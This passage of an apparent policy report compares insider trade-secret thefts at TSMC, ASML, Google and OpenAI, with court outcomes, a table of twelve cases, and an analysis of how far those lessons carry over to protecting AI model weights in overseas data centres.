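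Photographing a screen, like using the notebook in the Samsung case, lets a thief take information without any file leaving the company's network. But model weights are far too large to take either way. Someone who wanted weights from a former colleague would have to ask for much more, either a copy of the file or the use of the colleague's access. Some people who would show a friend a document on a laptop would presumably refuse that.

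### How TSMC noticed

TSMC detected irregularities, investigated them internally and reported the case to prosecutors on 8 July 2025. It has not said publicly what the irregularities were. In a March 2026 order that kept the two Chens in custody, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court listed records from TSMC's employee accounts and monitoring system among the evidence. The records may have shown staff opening files at odd times or without an obvious reason, but a tip may have come first and the records only confirmed it.

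Either way, the engineers had to open the files on TSMC's systems before anyone could photograph them, which left a record. But Samsung's access records apparently alerted no one. The value of such records depends on whether someone reviews them and can tell unusual work from ordinary work.

TSMC was slow to notice the leak, reporting it to prosecutors almost two years after Wu's meeting with Chen. Chen Wei-chieh's use of a colleague's password may have caused further delay, because a log records which account opened a file but not who was using it. Prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko in August 2025 and Chen Wei-chieh in January 2026.

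The court noted that Chen Wei-chieh promptly replaced his phone and work computer after learning of the investigation from Chen Li-ming. Chen Li-ming had deleted messages. The judges treated both men's actions as possible attempts to destroy evidence and cited them as a reason to keep the two in custody.

### The sentences

The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its judgment on 27 April 2026.

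| Defendant | Part in the case | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer who collected the secrets for Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years in prison | Rejected on 30 July 2026 |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC employee who sent him pictures of files | 6 years in prison | Rejected on 30 July 2026 |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer who let him photograph files | 3 years in prison | None |
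| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer who let him photograph files | 2 years in prison | None |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee who destroyed evidence | 10 months, suspended, and a fine of NT$1 million | Still pending on 30 July 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming properly | Fine of NT$150 million, suspended for three years | None |

The court suspended the company's fine, worth about $4.8 million, on condition that Tokyo Electron Taiwan pay the same total, with NT$100 million going to TSMC in compensation and NT$50 million to the treasury. Prosecutors had asked for a smaller fine of NT$120 million and longer prison terms of 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko.

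Ko received the shortest prison term because he had helped the court establish what happened. Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying secrets and sending them to Chen Li-ming, but denied that this broke the National Security Act. The judges said his sentence was long because the secrets came from TSMC's 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, which was still in development and a later generation than the 2-nanometre one.

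Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit accepted the ruling in May (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). The Supreme Court then dismissed both Chens' appeals, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). It is unclear whether the court has since decided Lu's appeal.

### Taiwan's National Security Act

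These sentences are much heavier than the probation that Micron's two former engineers received. Micron's settlement explains some of the difference, but the law had also changed. In 2022 Taiwan added economic espionage to its National Security Act, with special protection for trade secrets in "national core key technologies". The offence in Chen Wei-chieh's case was copying and leaking such a secret, intending it to be used abroad.

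Prosecutors therefore had to show that the secrets belonged to a protected technology and that the intended use was foreign. On the first point, the court had a written reply from Taiwan's economy ministry. On the second, Domino Theory reported that Tokyo Electron's status as a Japanese company was crucial, even though Chen Li-ming worked for its Taiwan branch. The judgment brought the first convictions under the 2022 protections (Bruyas, 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*), and the case was the first against a company.

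The government had promoted these protections as a defence against China. In *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*, the legal scholar Chang Chung-hsin (2026) traces them from a 2002 draft law through criminal penalties for trade-secret theft in 2013 to the 2022 amendment. But the two prominent TSMC cases of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor, Intel. TSMC accuses its former executive Lo Wei-jen of leaking secrets to Intel, where he started work soon after leaving TSMC. Prosecutors were still investigating him in April 2026.

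### Tokyo Electron's part in the leak

Judge Chang Ming-huang said Chen Li-ming had acted mainly to "improve his personal work performance", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found the organisation to be involved. According to *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat* (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025), industry veterans saw no clear reason for the company to order the theft and risk its relationship with the world's biggest buyer of chipmaking equipment. Chipmakers already shared their ten-year technology plans with Tokyo Electron so that it could design suitable machines.

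The secrets also spread beyond Chen's phone. Investigators found TSMC material in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage, including information on manufacturing processes, equipment and chemicals. This is consistent with Tokyo Electron's 2025 statement that it had no evidence of a leak to third parties, because Tokyo Electron and its subsidiary are not third parties to each other. It is unclear how many Tokyo Electron employees saw the material or knew where it came from.

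The court found a commercial motive, and the beneficiary was a partner from a friendly country, so the case is not evidence that an adversary state directs such thefts. It does suggest that screening people for links to hostile governments would miss some insiders. Nothing reported about Chen or the three employees who helped him suggests such a link, and the desire for better results could motivate a salesman in any country.

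TSMC has kept Tokyo Electron as a supplier. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that the leak was an individual's mistake and that Tokyo Electron remained a very good supplier (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Chairman*). TSMC may have believed this, but it also had few alternatives, since only a handful of companies make such equipment. An AI developer might be equally reluctant to leave a cloud company whose technician had stolen something, especially if no other company had enough chips to rent.

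### The former ASML engineer who helped a contact in Russia

ASML's lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel depend on them for their most advanced chips. On 10 July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison for helping someone in Russia with chipmaking. Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025) named him as German Aksenov, a 43-year-old Russian.

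In 2015 Aksenov joined Mapper Lithography, a Dutch firm that a Russian state company had helped finance, according to Computable's *ASML opnieuw dupe van bedrijfsspionage* (2024). Mapper went bankrupt in 2018 and ASML took on some of its staff, including him. He also worked for the Dutch chipmaker NXP.

Investigators found large numbers of ASML and NXP files on storage devices at his home. The court thought it implausible that he had needed them for his work, since many had nothing to do with his duties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*. It convicted him of breaking European Union sanctions, which forbid giving Russia technical assistance of this kind. It also convicted him of computer intrusion, so having a valid employee login was evidently no defence to that charge.

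The sanctions conviction covered chip manufacturing files that Aksenov shared online between January 2023 and August 2024, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reported that the files contained information for setting up production lines. At his trial, Aksenov admitted copying files, sending some to Russia and giving advice. He said he had kept ASML's files for his own use and had never asked himself whether sending them to Russia was allowed, Euronews' *Dutch court convicts man for sharing sensitive knowledge from tech giant ASML* (2025) reported.

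Prosecutors had alleged a more serious crime, in which he delivered USB sticks in Moscow and received €40,000 in cash, according to NL Times' *Dutch prosecutors seek 4-year prison term for Russian ex-ASML worker* (2025). The court acquitted him on both points, and Reuters attributed his sentence of three years, rather than the four prosecutors wanted, to the lack of evidence of payment. The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over tech espionage* added that he would be banned from the Netherlands for 20 years after his release. He had two weeks to appeal, and it is unclear whether he did.

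The court also did not establish that Aksenov worked for Russian intelligence. Prosecutors initially accused him of contacting the FSB, Russia's security service. According to Computable's account of a hearing, the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, reported that he had been in touch with a Russian intelligence officer. Aksenov denied being a spy. The AIVD's report makes a state connection more plausible here than in the TSMC case, but the convictions concern help for a person in Russia, and nobody has shown publicly who that person worked for.

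The judges dismissed the objection that some of the files were out of date. They reasoned that old information can be very valuable to a country that knows much less. Jinhua was willing to pay for an older DRAM process, which supports their view.

The court could not determine exactly when Aksenov took the files. Reuters reported that he was arrested in August 2023, but he was still sharing files a year later, so 2024 seems more likely. It is also unclear whether ASML or NXP noticed the copying before the authorities did.

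### The theft by an ASML employee in China

In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The South China Morning Post reported that the company said the theft might have broken export controls, and that it had informed the authorities and started an internal review. ASML initially concluded that the loss was not "material to our business", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML Says Ex-Employee in China Stole Chipmaking Tool Info*.

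The data came from Teamcenter, a program in which ASML stores technical information about its machines. Bloomberg's sources said this central store included details of the lithography systems needed to make some of the world's most advanced chips. They said the employee took technological information but no hardware. ASML has not disclosed which machines the stolen files described.

At the time, export restrictions prevented ASML from selling its most advanced machines in China, but an employee there could still access a store of information about its products. It is unclear whether this employee could open the files on the restricted machines. If so, some of the knowledge behind those machines was accessible from China. The American export rule for the UAE leaves a similar gap because it covers chips but not the storage of weights.

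Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, played down the loss, comparing the stolen information to "one piece of a puzzle you don't have the box for", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former ASML Employee Took Stolen Company Secrets to Huawei, Says Report*. The comparison is plausible, though he had an obvious reason to reassure investors. A few documents would not be enough to build a lithography machine, which combines a huge number of parts from many suppliers, whereas someone who stole a complete weights file would have the whole model.

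Two people familiar with ASML's investigation later told Bloomberg that the employee had potential ties to a Chinese state-sponsored entity and had stolen the data on its behalf, according to Dissent (2023), *Ex-ASML Employee Accused of Data Theft Is Being Probed*. Later in 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the employee had gone to work for Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-ASML Staff Accused of Theft Went to Work for Huawei, NRC Says*.

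These reports may describe different motives. An engineer who copies files and then joins Huawei may only want to impress a new employer, which is what judges suspected in the case of the SK Hynix employee in Shanghai. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and no court appears to have tested either claim. ASML itself disclosed the theft, so the case is fairly good evidence that staff at a foreign office can take files from a central store. The evidence that China's government was behind the theft is much weaker.

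ASML had also lost secrets earlier through people who knew each other from work. Two former employees founded XTAL in 2014 and worked with two former colleagues to steal confidential information, according to eeNews Europe's *ASML admits Chinese data theft may have broken export controls*. XTAL had a Chinese parent company, but in 2019 ASML described the episode as theft rather than espionage.

### Different beneficiaries, similar access

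The recent TSMC and ASML thefts benefited a Japanese supplier, someone in Russia and, if NRC is right, Huawei. They all depended on staff with legitimate access to their company's central files. Chen Li-ming no longer had such access, so he found people who did.

Tighter permissions would have helped in some of these cases. Aksenov kept many files that were irrelevant to his job, and a system that showed him only what he needed would have left him with less to share. But Wu and Ko could see TSMC's secrets in their normal work, and TSMC could not have hidden the files from them without making that work harder. Once they had decided to help Chen, they needed only a phone camera to copy the files.

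AI developers have an advantage over chipmakers in limiting insider access. Process engineers have to read the recipe to do their jobs, but servers can load a model's weights without anyone reading them. A developer could therefore in principle let a data centre run a model without giving any technician there permission to open or copy the weights.

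## Google and OpenAI: insider cases at AI companies

None of the three main American insider cases at AI companies involves an allegation that anyone took model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied documents about the company's AI supercomputers while starting a business in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Three other engineers face charges over chip secrets, including some of Google's, that allegedly reached Iran. An OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial, accused of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met.

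### Ding's files on Google's supercomputers

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and also uses graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together, and much of the skill is in keeping them all busy. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding's files described systems built on both kinds of chip, the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer, and a network card Google designed to move data quickly between the machines.

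The files Ding took could have helped a company build a computer for training and running AI models, but they would not have given it a model. They are still relevant to foreign data centres. If Google runs its own chips abroad, it has to send the hardware and the software that operates it, so local staff may see some of this material. The documents explaining the design could stay in the United States.

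Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company. According to the indictment, the offer was about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. Google did not know about either company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

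Most people in the chip cases who copied files for a new job did so shortly before they left. Ding stayed at Google for more than a year and a half after he began copying files, so extra monitoring of employees who had given notice would have started far too late. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

### Why Google noticed late

Google had many of the usual controls. The indictment described guards, cameras and badge readers at its buildings, two-factor authentication for staff accounts, and a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers out of the network. Google also analysed badge and login records for signs of misuse. Prosecutors said Ding changed the form of the material before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

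Google got its first warning in early December 2023, when it detected that Ding had uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material in his possession. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Within days he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024.

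Google discovered the rest largely by luck. At the end of December, after Ding had resigned, it learned that he had presented himself as a company's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads that had begun in May 2022. Google's records had therefore contained the evidence for up to 19 months. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

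The badge records were also misleading. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned his badge at the entrance to a Google building, so he seemed to be at work. A company can compare badge and login records to spot someone working from an unexpected place, but this is less useful if a colleague falsifies one of them. A foreign data centre that relied on badge records to show who had been near the servers would have the same weakness.

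At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them, but the jury disagreed. That broad access may help explain the delay in detection, because one more engineer opening a widely shared document would hardly stand out. Far fewer people need access to model weights, so unusual access should in principle be easier to notice.

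### The conviction and the partial acquittal

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, and police arrested him in Newark, California (Fortune, 2024). When it announced the charges, the US Department of Justice accused him of "secretly trying to go into business with Chinese competitors". In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the indictment to cover seven categories of trade secrets, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

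On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but upheld the convictions for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and the evidence too weak to prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

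Prosecutors did have some evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state. He had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing power. His presentations to investors cited national policies that favoured AI. Prosecutors also said he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping one or both with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

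This evidence fits an ambitious founder at least as well as a spy. A founder seeking money in China has reason to praise Chinese industrial policy, even if no official has asked for Google's files. No evidence comparable to Xu's messages in the jet-engine case has emerged about Ding. He seems to have stolen the secrets for his own business and hoped the government would support it.

On 19 October, the State Department nonetheless sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and the start-up investor MiraclePlus with three related funds and partnerships. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of these entities' shares or debt. The sanctions do not contradict the acquittal, because the law behind them covers foreigners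 who take part in or benefit from a significant theft, even if no government is involved. But the sanctions are not a court finding that MiraclePlus knew where Ding's technology came from.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing. Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Defendants normally appeal after sentencing, so the judge has probably sentenced him, but it is unclear what the sentence was.

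### Phone-chip secrets and Iran

In February 2026 federal prosecutors in California charged two sisters who had worked at Google and one sister's husband, who worked for another chip designer. They are charged with conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. All three are presumed innocent. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since their arrest that month.

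The secrets concerned phone processors, including Google's Tensor chip, and particularly their security and cryptography. The Tensor phone chip is different from the Tensor Processing Units in Ding's files, so the case is more about an AI company's hardware business than its AI. It still has some bearing on model weights, because data centres also rely on security features built into chips to keep secrets from the people who run the machines. However, phone and data-centre chips are different products, and nothing in the charges indicates that anyone wanted the designs in order to gain access to a model.

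Prosecutors say that while working at Google, one sister transferred hundreds of the company's files to an outside messaging service. Google's security systems detected her activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. She then allegedly signed a statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information. According to the indictment, she and her husband later photographed screens showing secrets from both their employers. She took about two dozen of these photos the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, and they were opened on a device linked to her while she was there.

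Google's monitoring appears to have worked better than it did against Ding. It stopped further copying from Google's network but could not recover the files that had already left. Google had asked both Ding and this engineer for a signed statement, and if prosecutors are right, both statements were false. Such statements may be useful in court, as the obstruction charge suggests, but companies should not treat them as evidence that they have their files back. The charges came two and a half years after Google raised the alarm.

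The charges do not include economic espionage, although public discussion of the case has focused on Iran. Opening a file in Iran would expose the secret to the Iranian authorities, who could demand a traveller's phone, but it does not show that they asked for the secret or received it.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

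Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room or attend meetings there, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates. Prosecutors say that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. That day OpenAI's security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, and the FBI arrested him the same day.

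He had allegedly used a productivity tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Employees routinely make such searches, so they would have been a poor warning sign. Prosecutors also say he researched recording devices through his wife's account with an AI chatbot, which OpenAI's workplace monitoring presumably did not cover.

OpenAI took about two days to find the recorder, whereas Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. The comparison somewhat overstates how good OpenAI's detection was, because a device behind a television is easier to recognise as wrong than one more file transfer. It is also unclear why staff looked there. If they found it by chance, OpenAI might take much longer to find the next one.

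OpenAI executives often used the meeting room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, the company's technical progress and its dealings with governments, so a recording could have captured valuable algorithmic insights. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

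Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications. The charge carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. His trial is due to start in January 2027, 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) reported.

### Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia

American officials presented the arrest as a national security matter from the start. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". But AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out that the complaint does not allege spying. Prosecutors raised Alfozan's Saudi ties mainly to argue that he would flee.

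Prosecutors said the OpenAI engineer had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family in 2025 and 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), the royal was allegedly recruiting him for a new AI project in Saudi Arabia and told him in May that the country needed him more than the United States did. He allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement.

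Alfozan had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October for himself, his wife and their baby son. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported that his wife and son left without him after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. His lawyers say the official is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

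The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount. Judge Alex Tse said this "seems like a blank check" and on 19 October ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. On 24 November, Tse reversed that decision and released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

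The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Both statements can be true. For now, there is public evidence that a powerful Saudi wanted to hire him and that the Saudi government wanted him out of jail, but none that either asked him to record anything.

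Governments are allowed to recruit engineers, and consulates often help citizens whom foreign police have arrested, though they rarely offer unlimited money. An intelligence service could also start with a job offer, as the officer pursuing GE's secrets started with an invitation to give a talk. A developer could not tell from the offer alone whether it was ordinary recruitment or espionage. Telling them apart would be harder in a country such as Saudi Arabia that wants both to hire AI engineers and to host American data centres, because staff and officials would be in routine contact there.

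### Whether anyone was after the weights

Each insider appears to have targeted something that suited their job and likely purpose. Ding worked on Google's computing systems and wanted to sell a supercomputer, so a copy of a Google model would have added little to his pitch to investors. The sisters worked on chips. A hidden recorder could capture only what people said. These three cases might have looked the same even if model weights had been stored unprotected on a shared drive.

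The cases also provide little evidence of how well the weights were protected. None of the public accounts describes a failed attempt to copy weights, so nobody outside the companies knows whether a control would have stopped one. There is some reason to doubt Google's controls, because Ding evaded its monitoring with ordinary documents. But a weights file is much harder to move unnoticed, and Google may have guarded its models more closely than it guarded its design documents.

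OpenAI's statement about its weights offers limited reassurance, because it concerns one incident and the company has not said publicly which records it checked or how far back it looked. In early December 2023, Google knew only about Ding's latest uploads. It could truthfully have said that it had seen no sign of the earlier ones, even though they were already in its logs.

Ding and Alfozan both had one-way tickets out of the United States when the FBI intervened, one day before departure in one case and three days before in the other. Staff at an overseas data centre in their own country would already be outside the United States and would not need to book a flight.

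## How the thefts compare and what carries over to model weights

Most of the insiders who took secrets from engine makers, chipmakers and AI companies used access that came with their jobs, and many were changing employers. A thief who wanted model weights would also need someone with access, but that person would have to remove one enormous file rather than a notebook or a few photographs, so some past thefts are a much better guide to foreign data centres than others.

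Most of the thefts followed one of six routes. The chip cases mainly illustrate copying by departing employees, requests from former colleagues, and know-how that people carried with them. The jet-engine cases illustrate the other three: recruited local staff, who work at an overseas site and secretly serve an intelligence service; insider-assisted intrusions, in which an insider gives outside hackers a way into the network; and recruited experts, who are lured into handing over know-how, often with a paid trip or a job offer.

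### Twelve cases

In the column on state direction, "absent" means only that the reported charges and verdicts include no such claim.

| Case | Who had access | Route | What they took | Who stood to benefit | State direction | How it came to light | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safran, Suzhou | Product manager and IT security manager | Recruited local staff; insider-assisted intrusion | No known files; alleged malware on a visitor's laptop | Chinese engine makers | Alleged against the staff | American law enforcement alerted French officials | Charges against ten people, no known arrests |
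| GE Aviation, United States | Engineer | Recruited expert | A presentation, then only documents GE had approved | Chinese engine makers | Proved | FBI investigation of undisclosed origin | 20 years for the Chinese officer, then a prisoner exchange |
| Micron, Taiwan | Two engineers at the subsidiary | Departing-employee copying | Memory-chip files | UMC and possibly Jinhua | Alleged, not proved | Micron found the copying | Probation for the engineers, fines for UMC |
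| Samsung, South Korea | Process engineer | Carried know-how | Recipe on twelve notebook pages | CXMT | Absent | Chance find in another investigation | Prison for two recruits; alleged copyist in hiding |
| SK Hynix, Shanghai | Employee at the Chinese branch | Departing-employee copying | About 4,000 printed pages | The employee and possibly Huawei | Absent | Security staff noticed unusual activity | Five years in prison |
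| SK Hynix, image sensors | Employee of the Chinese subsidiary | Departing-employee copying | Printed and photographed documents | The employee, in a job application | Absent | Not reported | 18 months in prison |
| TSMC, Taiwan | Three employees | Former-colleague request | Photographs of process files | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Absent | TSMC noticed irregularities | Two to ten years in prison |
| ASML, Netherlands | Engineer | No clear fit; closest to recruited expert | Chip manufacturing files | A contact in Russia | Alleged, not proved | Not reported | Three years in prison |
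| ASML, China | Employee in China | Departing-employee copying or recruited local staff | Data from a central store | Huawei or a state-linked entity, according to different reports | Alleged by anonymous sources | Not reported | No known trial |
| Google, supercomputers | Software engineer | Departing-employee copying | More than 2,000 pages | The engineer's own start-up | Alleged, not proved | Google noticed late uploads, then searched its records | Just under a year in prison; appeal under way |
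| Google, phone chips | Two sisters at Google and one sister's husband at another company | No clear fit | Alleged processor secrets | Unknown | Absent | Google's security systems | Charges, no known verdict |
| OpenAI, United States | Engineer with no permission to enter the room | No clear fit | Possibly recorded conversations | Unknown | Absent | Staff found the recorder | Trial due in January 2027 |

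### Patterns and exceptions

Most of the insiders had legitimate access and did not need to break into anything. The clearest exceptions were at OpenAI and TSMC. The OpenAI engineer allegedly entered a room that was off limits to him. At TSMC, one employee used a colleague's password, and the man who collected the secrets no longer worked there.

Seven of the twelve cases involve a job move, counting the ASML employee who reportedly joined Huawei. The cases with the best evidence that an intelligence service was involved are those of the GE engineer and the two employees in Suzhou, none of whom were changing jobs. This makes sense, because a secret source is useful only while he keeps his access. Extra monitoring of people who have resigned would therefore probably catch more commercial thieves than spies.

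Five cases involved a company's site in another country, and in all five the insider worked there. One of the SK Hynix employees in China was Korean, so local nationals are not the only risk at a foreign site. These cases do not show that foreign offices are more dangerous than headquarters, because seven cases began in the company's home country and nobody has published a count of foreign offices without thefts.

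The GE case is the only one in which a court found that a government had directed the attempt. Prosecutors usually prove such a link through communications, payments or a documented relationship, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Xu's own messages helped prove it in the GE case. MLex reported that the judge in the case against Ding, the Google engineer, said the evidence merely suggested that "he developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" and saw no sign that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with that government. The court records don't show whether governments direct few of these thefts or whether the evidence is in countries where American and European investigators cannot collect it.

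The public cases are also an uneven sample, because companies don't report every breach. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the think tank IAPS, says that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. OpenAI may have been right, but it is hard for a company's own investigators to rule out a foreign government's involvement.

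In most cases where it is publicly known how the theft was discovered, the company itself noticed it. Micron found that former employees had copied its files, which led to the raid on UMC, according to Fox Business' *Micron and UMC's Trade Secrets Debacle is a Red Flag*. Safran and Samsung are the exceptions, and GE may be another. But companies usually noticed only after the material had left. A chipmaker that discovers a theft late may still have years before a rival can use the material, whereas an AI developer might have no time.

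Punishments varied too much to deter theft reliably. Ding received one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The man who collected TSMC's secrets received ten years.

### Stealing know-how and stealing weights

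Much of the stolen know-how resembles algorithmic insights, which are hard to contain. In a July 2026 RAND report based partly on the views of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the risk depends on how small and simple an insight is, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Samsung's recipe was vulnerable on at least the first three counts. Its essentials fitted into a notebook, engineers needed it to do their jobs, and it existed both in documents and in people's heads.

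RAND's researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most important ideas in AI are also among the most compact. Thiergart called algorithmic secrets much harder to secure than weights, because such a secret may amount to a couple of lines of code.

The RAND report lists 44 ways of stealing insights. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six, mainly because people can communicate insights. These include leaks through former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. They resemble what happened at TSMC and in the approach to GE. Bribing staff and placing a spy among job applicants were already on the list for weights. The lists therefore support the view that lessons about recruiting insiders carry over to weights better than lessons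 about notebooks and casual conversations, though the lists reflect experts' judgement and not a record of actual weight thefts.

Weights are easier to contain than ideas because a developer can keep them on servers and off laptops, which removes many opportunities for theft. A company can't confine an idea that its researchers need to discuss. Its main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. But the two kinds of secret overlap, because someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques behind the model.

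Stolen weights are easier to use than the secrets taken in the CXMT and Ding cases. CXMT still needed a factory, equipment and about seven years to mass-produce its chips. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell Google's files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. To use them, Ding would have had to raise money and build a supercomputer. Someone with stolen weights needs only suitable chips and the ordinary skill to run a model on them. A thief without chips could sell the file to anyone who had them.

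A single success is therefore worth more to a weights thief. Chen Li-ming kept asking TSMC's staff for secrets for about two years, and each request gave the company another chance to notice. A thief with one complete copy of the weights doesn't need to return. But an incomplete copy is probably worth much less than an incomplete recipe. Half a recipe can still save a rival some experiments, but a model is unlikely to work properly with half its weights missing, so a developer that interrupts the copying may lose little.

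Weights also lose their commercial value faster than Samsung's recipe, which apparently stayed useful for years. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to bring a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power, so stolen weights are most valuable immediately. The danger from stolen weights may fade more slowly, because a model that can help with cyberattacks keeps that ability after better models appear. The harm it could still do would depend partly on how many of the flaws it can exploit remain unfixed.

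### How far file size protects weights

IAPS describes weights as "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation, and moving it out unnoticed is hard. The report draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Its agreement with RAND is not fully independent, because Brass Gershovich is also the first author of RAND's 2026 report, though the point about memorisation hardly needs expert support.

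The large size of a weights file helps most against outside hackers, who have to move it across a network. If a site allowed only one gigabyte out each day, a two-terabyte file would take more than five years to leave. Few sites that serve millions of users could set so low a limit on all their traffic. A looser limit could still give the developer time to notice a theft, and it may be workable because the text of a model's answers takes up very little space compared with its weights.

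The size of the weights offers much less protection against people inside the building. One person can carry the drives that hold them, and the RAND report lists the removal of devices and storage among the physical threats. Data centres routinely replace equipment and move large files between their own machines, so neither would necessarily look suspicious. Someone who works there every day has more time than an intruder and a reason to be near the servers.

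Insiders differ in what they can do. A guard may be able to reach a machine but not read its contents, while an administrator may be able to open files without entering the server hall. A drive full of encrypted weights is useless without the key. The main protections against people on site are encryption, restricted permissions and the attention of other staff.

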